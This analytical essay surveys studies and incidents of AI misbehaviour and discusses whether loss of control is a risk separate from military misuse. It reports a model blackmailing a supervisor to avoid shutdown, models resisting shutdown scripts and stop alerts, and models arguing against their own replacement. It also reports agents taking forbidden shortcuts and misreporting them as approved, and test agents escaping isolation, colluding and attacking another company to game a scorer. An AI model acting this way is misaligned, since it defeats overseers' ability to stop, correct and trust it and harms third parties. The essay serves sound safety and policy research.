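In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails. As Thorstad describes the experiment, the model could infer from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown.

The blackmail threat was a means of staying in operation, so it has the form Bostrom described. But the supervisor was fictional, and the emails supplied both the danger to the model and the material for blackmail. The setup resembles a thriller plot, so the model could have produced the threat by continuing a familiar kind of story. The experiment is good evidence that a leading model can resort to blackmail in some situations, but weak evidence about how often one would do so in actual use, or why.

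### Thirteen models and a shutdown script

In a plainer setting, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems. The models had to run a command to request each new problem. Partway through, the researchers told them that the next request would run a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

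This resembles the off-switch example. The models had a task, shutdown would interrupt it, and nobody had told them that shutdown mattered more. Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with shutdown, which reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

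Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made the instructions clearer still. They told three leading models that they only had to keep requesting problems to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the operators were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one.

That explanation should have made any system that valued its own survival resist more, but all three models complied. The result fits better with models that were trying to do what the operators wanted but mistakenly treated the maths problems as the priority until someone told them otherwise.

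Thorstad accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He denies that the experiments support the stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions are leading to an existential catastrophe. Nothing harmful was at stake in the maths problems, and one study of one task is limited evidence for such a broad claim. Clearer instructions also removed the behaviour. Most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky, so the results for the other twelve models could count against widespread resistance.

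His point about Grok 4 holds only for models instructed to comply. Without that instruction, three of the thirteen models resisted nearly every time, and they were the most capable. An operator who needs to stop a system in a hurry may not have thought to write one beforehand. Still, instructions are easy to write, and Bostrom's agent would have the same reason to protect itself whatever its operators told it.

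### Models that argue against their own replacement

Asking a model whether it wants to survive reveals little, because its training may have taught it to say no. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether models judged the same scenario inconsistently when their role changed. The study generated 1,000 scenarios comparing an AI system already in use with a proposed replacement, which scored up to five percentage points better on average in standard tests. Each of 23 models judged every scenario twice, once as the old system and once as the new one.

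A model that follows the evidence should give the same advice whether it plays the old system or the new one. The researchers counted self-preservation when a model recommended keeping the old system while playing that system, but switching while playing the new one. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The rates ran from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning. When playing the old system, models often invented drawbacks of switching that the scenario didn't mention, then dismissed the same drawbacks as negligible when playing the new one.

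Some of this could be simple advocacy, since the models were speaking for whichever system they had been assigned, and advocacy is weak evidence of a model's own preferences. To check, Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge the scenarios as neutral outsiders. Advice given in the new system's role usually matched the neutral judgment. In the most biased models, advice given in the old system's role did not, so the distortion came mainly from the models defending the old system's place.

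The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two points better, which left the most room for excuses. It also appeared when the choice was clearer. In another version, where the old system was more likely than its replacement to produce malicious or insecure code, six models still showed the bias in 31% to 78% of scenarios.

The wording affected how often the bias appeared. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B, a Chinese model, showed it in 77% of scenarios. Instructing the model to accept replacement reduced this to 32%, while describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one reduced it only to 68%.

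The effect of reasoning is harder to reconcile with Bostrom's argument. If a model defended its place because it had worked out that survival was useful, more reasoning shouldn't weaken the defence. But the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 70% with little reasoning to 38% with a lot, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 86% to 42% when it reasoned before answering. This looks more like a habit of speaking for the assigned role, which reasoning corrects, than a plan.

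Another possible explanation is that models often suspect they are being tested and may behave better when they do. Telling the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation lowered its rate from 33% to 20%. However, the 33% figure had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between runs, so the drop may be partly chance.

A low rate doesn't guarantee good judgement either. When the researchers used real test results and real model names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with worse scores.

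### Shortcuts at work

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave agents ordinary jobs in a simulated workspace with files, policies, logs and tools. Each of their seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut that the agent's instructions never suggest. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because its team is short of credits. The agent can scale the service down and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another task, the agent has to finish an analysis before its computer shuts down, and the shortcut is to interfere with the shutdown.

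Ten models did each task in eight versions, three times each, which makes 1,680 runs. A program then checked what had changed in the workspace, so the count didn't rely on what the agents said about their reasons. After the researchers had settled two unclear cases by hand, the total was 86 runs with a shortcut, or 5.1%. The reported differences between versions imply these counts:

| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
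|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with a vague policy on the shortcut | 14 |
| Baseline, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Success described as critical, in existential terms | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising the rate at which agents took the shortcut from 1.9% to 17.6%. The agents could then finish the task only by breaking the rule, but in 173 of the 210 runs they still didn't break it. Telling them that success was critical made no difference.

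The two versions with a permitted shortcut come closest to the test with the factory's generator. Given the same permission, agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, which is good evidence that usefulness influenced their choices. But these 18 runs shouldn't count as disobedience, because the shortcut was permitted. Without them, agents took a shortcut that was forbidden or covered by a vague policy in 68 of 1,260 runs, or 5.4%.

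Models differed widely, which an average for "AI agents" does not show. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 66.3% of the 86 cases and took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs. The other eight models took it in 2.2% of theirs, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never took it. Three of the seven tasks produced 84.9% of the cases. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and noted that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

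Confusion about the rules doesn't explain most of the cases. The researchers reviewed the records with the help of an AI model and judged that in 83 of the 86 cases, the agent took the shortcut in order to complete its task. In 74 of these it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that set the limit, though opening a document doesn't prove that the model took it in. When the researchers repeated the blocked version with the Gemini models, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an official way to report that the task was stuck reduced this to 4 of 18.

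Some agents also misreported what they had done. In one run, a Gemini agent described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat such statements as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. The tasks were short and had no real users, so 5.1% isn't an estimate of how often agents misbehave in real workplaces.

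### Agents in charge of a computer

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) puts seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer. It defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needs. This is narrower than defining it as gaining the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, because it excludes power the task requires.

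Each model worked through a sequence of ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models. An AI judge flagged 51 of them as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed on 40. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gemini's figure probably includes some cases that were simply mistakes. The model could see the names of the remaining tasks, and after finishing one it sometimes started the next without instructions, guessing from the name what the task was. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's cases to hallucination, meaning that the model acted on things it had made up.

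In two of the conditions, the models were told that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests. If the models sought power in order to survive, this should have increased the behaviour. But the AI judge flagged 1% of tasks when only the threat was added, compared with 2% when there was neither a threat nor a warning about cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 did show an instrumental response to the threat of shutdown, though a fairly harmless one. When its score was too low, it went back to repair tasks it had failed, and openly said it was doing so to avoid termination.

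Persistence seems to matter more. The models sought power in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, but in only 1% of tasks that took five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast sought power least often, partly because it gave up early on hard tasks, and it completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition. An agent that keeps trying has more chances to seek power, which is a problem for developers who train agents to finish long tasks.

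The low rates also leave out a behaviour that many people would call resistance to control, which Azarm and colleagues recorded separately as resistance to changing goals. They sometimes interrupted a model with a security alert that carried a code from its original instructions and ordered it to abandon the task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of its runs.

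Both models said they suspected the alert was fake. Claude Opus 4.6 argued that a real alert would have come as a system message rather than a user message, but the researchers had no way to send it a system message mid-conversation. GPT-5.2 asked for signed credentials. A careful employee might also question an unexpected order to stop work, so the refusals aren't good evidence of self-preservation. But whatever the reason for the refusals, operators would have had the same difficulty stopping the models in a real emergency.

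### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI was running it on tens of thousands of agents at once. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these went on to carry out the attack. Nearly all of the 700 ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

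Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored. METR had sent investigators, including one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, to OpenAI for six days. The Decoder, relaying OpenAI's account, had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test.

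Within hours of starting to share information, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them if they hadn't used the intended method. That method couldn't work for many of them, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs had no solution of the intended kind. So they looked for a way to fool the scorer, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

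They were wrong about the scorer. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting their answers.

Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in gaining infrastructure or login details that the agents could share. Most agents had several motives. The main one was the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or records for about 30%. An AI system did this sorting, and the investigators didn't have time to check it in detail.

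This is the closest real case so far to what Bostrom described. The agents had a task to pass, and passing seemed to require fooling the scorer. To do that, they needed information that they thought might be on another company's computers. Nobody had given them the goal of getting into those computers. They adopted it as a means, much as the grid system acquired an interest in weather forecasts. Many of the agents also wanted shared infrastructure without knowing exactly what they would use it for, which fits Bostrom's claim about resources.

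Confusion over instructions explains little of this behaviour, because the instructions clearly allowed only the intended method and agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had exchanged messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. A few considered alerting people, but none did.

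The agents' final goal is less clear. OpenAI wanted to measure their skill, and a faked pass on an impossible task would have defeated that purpose. In this respect, the agents resembled Omohundro's chess robot, which raises its counter of games won without playing chess. But their reasoning doesn't show whether they valued the score itself or had learned from training to keep going until something counted as success.

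Some agents ran experiments that risked ending their own runs so that other agents could learn more about the scorer, which doesn't fit a simple drive for survival. This is consistent with Bostrom's argument, because survival is useful only to an agent that can still help achieve its goal, and several of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves. One reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But the other agents often had different tasks, so helping them did not advance the agent's own task. Training may better explain why they helped, since an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases.

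The test also made the attack more likely. The agents' task was to break into software, so attacking another target was a smaller step than it would have been for an agent doing someone's accounts. The investigators couldn't run the main model again under different conditions, so they have no comparison case like the useless shortcut. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records, and found that it sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably. They also looked only at events up to 13 July, although OpenAI says its agents compromised more of the company's own systems after that.

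Incidents at Anthropic show why an agent's beliefs matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. If they believed this, they may have thought they were only doing the exercise. Many of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, knew they were exceeding their task.

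### METR's judgement of Anthropic's models

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR reviewed the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This is less comforting than the conclusion a reader could have drawn from the experiments before July, that serious misbehaviour was rare because developers had trained models well.

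The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Why a risk is low affects how long it is likely to stay low. Good behaviour that depends on weakness, like the machine's in the off-switch example, may disappear as models become more capable. But weakness can't explain all the good behaviour in the experiments. In *Instrumental Choices*, the agents were able to take the shortcuts, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did.

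But those shortcuts involved small budgets and simulated deadlines, so the models gave up very little by not taking them. Nobody has been able to test what the same models would do if they could gain a great deal of power and expected to keep it. Anthropic warns that making its models larger might suddenly change their capabilities and tendencies.

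## Is loss of control a separate risk from military misuse?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not acting for a hostile user. OpenAI had told them to hack, as the broadcaster KQED noted, but not to leave the test or break into another company's servers. People who treat loss of control as a separate risk have cases like this in mind. Others reply that people built the models, chose the test and failed to contain it, so the danger is still what people do with AI.

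One way to sort such cases is to ask whether the danger would remain if everyone who intends harm were removed. The wartime blackout wouldn't happen without the officer, but the winter blackout still would, because the engineer who set the task meant no harm and so would not be removed.

This test excludes only people who want to do harm. It still includes careless engineers, hurried managers and overconfident generals, so a danger that remains can be somebody's fault.

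### Four military cases

Suppose an officer orders a swarm of armed drones to attack a refugee convoy, and the drones obey. The attack would not happen unless someone wanted it. This is misuse, and the drones are under perfect control throughout.

Now suppose the officer orders the drones to destroy a missile launcher, and they hit a similarly shaped milk lorry instead. Nobody wanted to kill the driver, so removing everyone who intends harm would not remove the danger. But this is an error, not loss of control, because the officer can ground the drones as soon as someone notices the mistake. To distinguish the two, we also have to ask whether people can stop the system once they see what it is doing.

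In the third case they can't. A navy gives armed underwater drones the lawful task of keeping enemy warships out of a strait for 30 days. On day 20 the two countries agree on a ceasefire and the navy sends a recall signal. The drones ignore it and avoid the ships that come to collect them.

The drones might ignore the recall for two different reasons. The first is that an enemy would have good reason to send a fake recall, so the designers may have taught the drones to be suspicious. Suppose the drones value obeying a genuine recall and ignoring a fake one equally, and put the chance that this one is genuine at 30%. They stay, because staying has a 70% chance of being right. The second is that the drones may value only keeping the strait closed, in which case they would stay even if they were certain the recall was genuine. The navy could tell which reason applied by proving to the drones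 that the order was real, since only the suspicious drones would then come home.

Instrumental convergence matters to the classification because of cases like the second kind of drone. A fleet has reason to stay at sea, keep its orders unchanged and find more fuel whether it has to hold a strait, guard a port or escort aid ships. Bostrom's thesis therefore explains how people and machines could come into conflict without a hostile user. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, likewise says that the instrumental goals of a superintelligence "could conflict with human survival, even when the terminal [final] goal seems benign".

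Thorstad's objection applies here too, since drones that also cared enough about obeying the navy would come home. If he is right that developers will mostly build such drones, loss of control covers fewer cases. It still covers suspicious drones with a faulty code book, which are out of control for as long as the fault lasts, whatever they value.

Finally, suppose a government builds a program to take over a rival's computer networks and survive every attempt to remove it. Later the government wants to stop, but the program resists its makers' commands just as it resists the rival's. The result of the test depends on when we apply it. The case starts as misuse, because nobody would have built the program without wanting to harm the rival. It becomes loss of control once the program is loose, because the program would then carry on even if everyone who wanted the harm resigned.

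Something similar has happened with software that had no goals. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused roughly $10 billion in damage. Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, was among the companies that reported an attack.

Some people may release such systems on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) points to existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation. It reports credible fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

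### How the two risks differ

| | Military misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Whose purpose the harm serves | That of the commander, government or armed group behind it | The system's own objective, or nobody's |
| Who gains | The people who order it, at least for a while | Usually nobody, though a developer may have saved money or time by skipping safeguards |
| Safeguards aimed mainly at this risk | Limits on who has access, law, deterrence, and people who can refuse to take part | Alignment research, testing, monitoring, and shutdown controls that the system can't disable |
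| Evidence so far | Documented uses in war and espionage, though people often dispute the intent | Experiments and some real break-ins by agents under test, but no case in which people permanently lost control |

The best practical reason to treat loss of control and military misuse separately is that they need different safeguards. The threat of a war crimes trial may make a commander reconsider an order. Prison can't deter a machine, and the nearest equivalent, a threat to switch it off, could give it a reason to hide what it is doing. Alignment research can make the underwater drones come home, but it doesn't restrain people, so it doesn't protect the refugees from the officer.

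Some precautions work against both risks. Suppose the power lines to the hospitals have a switch that opens only if a grid engineer and a hospital manager turn separate keys. Then neither the officer's order nor the grid system's plan is enough to cut the hospitals off. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends measures of this general kind. Before using an AI system, an organisation would consider whether the setting is high-stakes, such as the military or critical infrastructure. It would then give the system only the tools and permissions the task requires. One advantage is that nobody has to work out the system's goals first.

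Shared precautions have limits, too. The officer could send soldiers to take both keys, and a sufficiently capable system might talk the manager into turning one. These threats require different defences, so an organisation that planned for only one would be badly prepared for the other.

### Where institutions draw the line

Governments and expert bodies mostly list loss of control separately from misuse, but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

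The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, along with ordinary unreliability. "Malfunction" is an odd word for the drones that value only a closed strait, since they are doing their task extremely well. It fits deliberate release even less well. Bengio and colleagues mention that possibility, suggesting that some people might want to free AI systems from restrictions because they have become emotionally attached to them.

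The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four risks that developers of the most advanced models have to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control here means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

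California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law distinguishes a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction from a model that evades the control of its developer or user. It also covers a model that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This third case could be misuse or loss of control, depending on whether somebody deployed the model for that purpose.

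China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, discusses weapons misuse separately from the loss of human control over advanced AI, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. For loss of control, it proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. The framework isn't binding, but Sheehan and Singer write that it could preview Chinese technical standards and perhaps regulations. The 2024 version had kept the two risks further apart. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, that version classed helping people acquire weapons knowledge as an "application" risk, and AI beyond human control as a "derivative" risk, along with job losses and the electricity that data centres use.

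The Chinese wording separates the two risks less clearly than the headings do. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by a professor of military law, quotes two passages from the 2025 framework under "loss of control". One describes an AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and competes with humanity for control. This is close to Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, except that the framework also expects the AI to become self-aware, which his argument doesn't require. The other describes a form of misuse, in which control is lost over *knowledge* of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, so that terrorists could learn to make them. An agreement to prevent "loss of control" could therefore refer to either risk, and diplomats would do well to check which one it covers.

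Casper and Mindermann's research agenda, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, also lists loss of control separately from cyber misuse and from biological and chemical security. It defines loss of control broadly, as any scenario in which AI comes to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. This includes cases where it happens by design and cases where control passes to AI gradually, without any system seizing it.

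Definitions also differ in how bad things have to get. Apollo Research reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and compared them by how much harm they would do and how hard the harm would be to interrupt. This produced three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic damage that US agencies use to identify a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though not impossible, to contain.
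- Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

If the navy disabled its runaway drones within an hour, before they did much damage, the incident would be a deviation. If the drones first sank a dozen tankers and closed the strait to trade for months, it would be bounded loss of control.

The Institute for Security and Technology's scale instead mainly tracks how far warning signs such as deception and unauthorised resource acquisition have spread. It has five warning levels above a normal level 0. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. At level 4, they are widespread in real use, or several appear in one case, with concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has failed and corrective measures no longer work.

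The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published five months before it. The agents were in a test, which suggests level 1, but they harmed another company and were trying to fool a scorer, which suggests level 4. The scale has no obvious level for a test that does damage outside the laboratory.

A bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025 defines loss of control far more broadly than Apollo's strictest category does. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise it, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system acts contrary to human instructions or outside its intended scope. Read literally, that could include minor failures, such as a chatbot writing three paragraphs when the user asked for two.

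These classifications largely omit armed forces. Bengio and colleagues' chapter on malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, and mentions hackers linked to states, but has no section on how armies fight. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems. So when an official list sets loss of control beside misuse, "misuse" mostly means misuse by criminals and terrorists. The lists support a distinction between intended and unintended harm, but they are weak evidence that governments have thought hard about how loss of control differs from *military* misuse.

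### How military competition can cause loss of control

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that dividing AI risks only into accidents and misuse is a mistake. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either a system failing or a person abusing it. They added a third perspective, structure, which looks at the conditions that make harmful decisions likely even if nobody is malicious, such as competition between armed forces.

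*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the incentive for rival AI teams to hurry. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

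Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower does better by overtaking if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*

The highest safety level the leader can choose without losing its lead is therefore Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. If *e* is 0.4, it can choose 0.5, and if *e* is 0.2, it can be completely safe.

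No team in this model wants a disaster, and the model includes no machine with goals of its own. Its percentages don't apply outside the model, because nobody can measure safety or enmity on such a scale, but the mechanism is realistic. Bengio and colleagues expect similar pressure on organisations that use AI, which may lead them to cut back on safeguards such as limited permissions when these are expensive or slow to develop.

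Competition also pushes people out of decisions. If enemy drones react within a second, an army whose drones wait a minute for an officer's approval will lose them. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. A system designed to respond faster than an officer can think would have left no time for that judgement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that militaries could become so dependent on automation that "humans no longer have meaningful control", a loss that doesn't require a machine that seeks power.

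Secrecy makes mistakes harder to notice and correct. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. The two companies were in the same industry and could talk to each other. If the agents had belonged to a secret military project and had broken into a foreign ministry, the ministry would have had good reason to think a hostile state was attacking it. The army responsible might not have known, or admitted, that the agents were its own.

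But secrecy can also reduce the risk. In the race model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams can be safer when they know less about one another's capabilities, because a follower that knows it is close behind has more reason to cut corners. Rivals may therefore reduce the risk by sharing what they learn about failures without revealing how far ahead they are.

Loss of control is more dangerous when the system is armed. A civilian system would have to acquire weapons before it could use force, while a military system may have them from the start. Armed forces also design weapons to keep working when an enemy tries to jam, deceive or capture them. The features that protect the underwater drones from the enemy also make them harder for their own navy to stop.

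Apollo Research says these pressures could lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one advanced system has, or can get, enough capability, resources and permissions for a single trigger to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. The trigger could be misalignment or a malfunction. People would have largely created this vulnerability themselves, through a series of decisions that may each have looked sensible.

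However, commanders want weapons they can recall, since their own soldiers are often the nearest targets. Armies also have strict chains of command and long experience of testing equipment, both of which young technology companies often lack. Competition is most dangerous when commanders are more afraid of falling behind a rival than of losing control of their own weapons.

### Do rivals share an interest in preventing it?

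In the race model, an enmity below 1 means that each side would prefer its rival's success to a disaster. Governments have sometimes acted as if they had this preference. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Casper and Mindermann think there is room for much more cooperation. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards. They also suggest research into hardware that would let companies, and perhaps states, prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing trade secrets. Cooperation is harder for military AI than for aircraft because a method that makes drones obey a recall more reliably also makes them better weapons, so an army might not want its rival to have it.

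Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to deter states from building a superintelligence. They argue that a state close to building one endangers its rivals, because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they suggest that states agree on what would provoke which response and build data centres away from cities.

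How credible the threat has to be depends on what the state expects from success. Suppose it values a superintelligence at 100 and would lose 50 if rivals sabotaged the project. If *d* is the chance that they detect and stop it, the attempt is worth

100(1 − *d*) − 50*d*

which is positive unless *d* is above two-thirds. Now suppose the state also believes that it has a 30% chance of losing control, which it values at −200. An undisturbed project is then worth only 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, and a *d* above one-sixth is enough to deter it. A state that takes loss of control seriously needs much less threatening. A state that thinks the danger is imaginary will see the threat as a rival's attempt to hold it back.

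Critics doubt that *d* could be high enough. RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned in 2025 whether states would see a decisive advance coming and whether sabotage would stop it for long. Jason Ross Arnold argued the same year that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, since a better algorithm can produce a sudden advance without more of either. Rivals would have to act before anything had happened, on intelligence that might be wrong, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on a weapon whose use is obvious. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that large data centres are hard to hide and that AI projects are easy to spy on.

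The proposal could also increase the danger it is supposed to prevent. A government that expects sabotage will want to spread its projects over many sites, and will again have reason to hide them and finish them quickly. A cyberattack on a half-trained system could damage the software that monitors it. An attack on a data centre could start a war, in which both sides would have more reason to hand decisions to machines.

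The proposal still has some value, because governments may attack one another's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and agreed limits would then be better than none. But the argument for it is strongest for a superintelligence that clearly threatens everyone, and much weaker for systems like the underwater drones, which can kill people but are not alarming enough to make a rival risk war.

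### California's suit against OpenAI

People can be answerable for a harm even when it counts as loss of control. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint doesn't accuse the company of wanting the attack.

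California has yet to prove the allegations in its complaint. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models, and that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It also alleges that agents have attacked foreign government databases holding health information, so the example of a foreign ministry is plausible.

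The state argues that OpenAI's conduct is a "public nuisance" because it seriously endangers the public. It wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

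*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." Gebru and her colleagues made much the same point about responsibility in 2023. Yet the complaint also relies on the idea of loss of control, citing OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These positions are compatible because a company can be responsible for what its agents do without being told to, just as a zoo that leaves a cage open is responsible for what the tiger does.

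The figure of 80 depends heavily on how loss of control is defined. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and by that definition there have probably been none so far. On Apollo Research's scale, most of the 80 would presumably count as deviations.

Suits like this one could make loss of control less likely by making developers pay for more of the damage it causes. This incentive acts on the developer, so it doesn't depend on the AI's goals. Suppose a company can save $10 million by skipping a month of tests, but doing so creates a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so society loses on balance if the company skips the tests. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $5 million, and skipping the tests is profitable.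 It stops being profitable once the company expects to pay for more than a fifth of the damage.

The distinction between loss of control and misuse is harder to apply to armed forces. The Tsinghua glossary suggests borrowing two tests from international law to decide when a state controls an AI system. For "overall control", the state only has to equip the system and organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular acts. The navy had overall control of its underwater drones, but it would fail the test for effective control because it had ordered them to come home.

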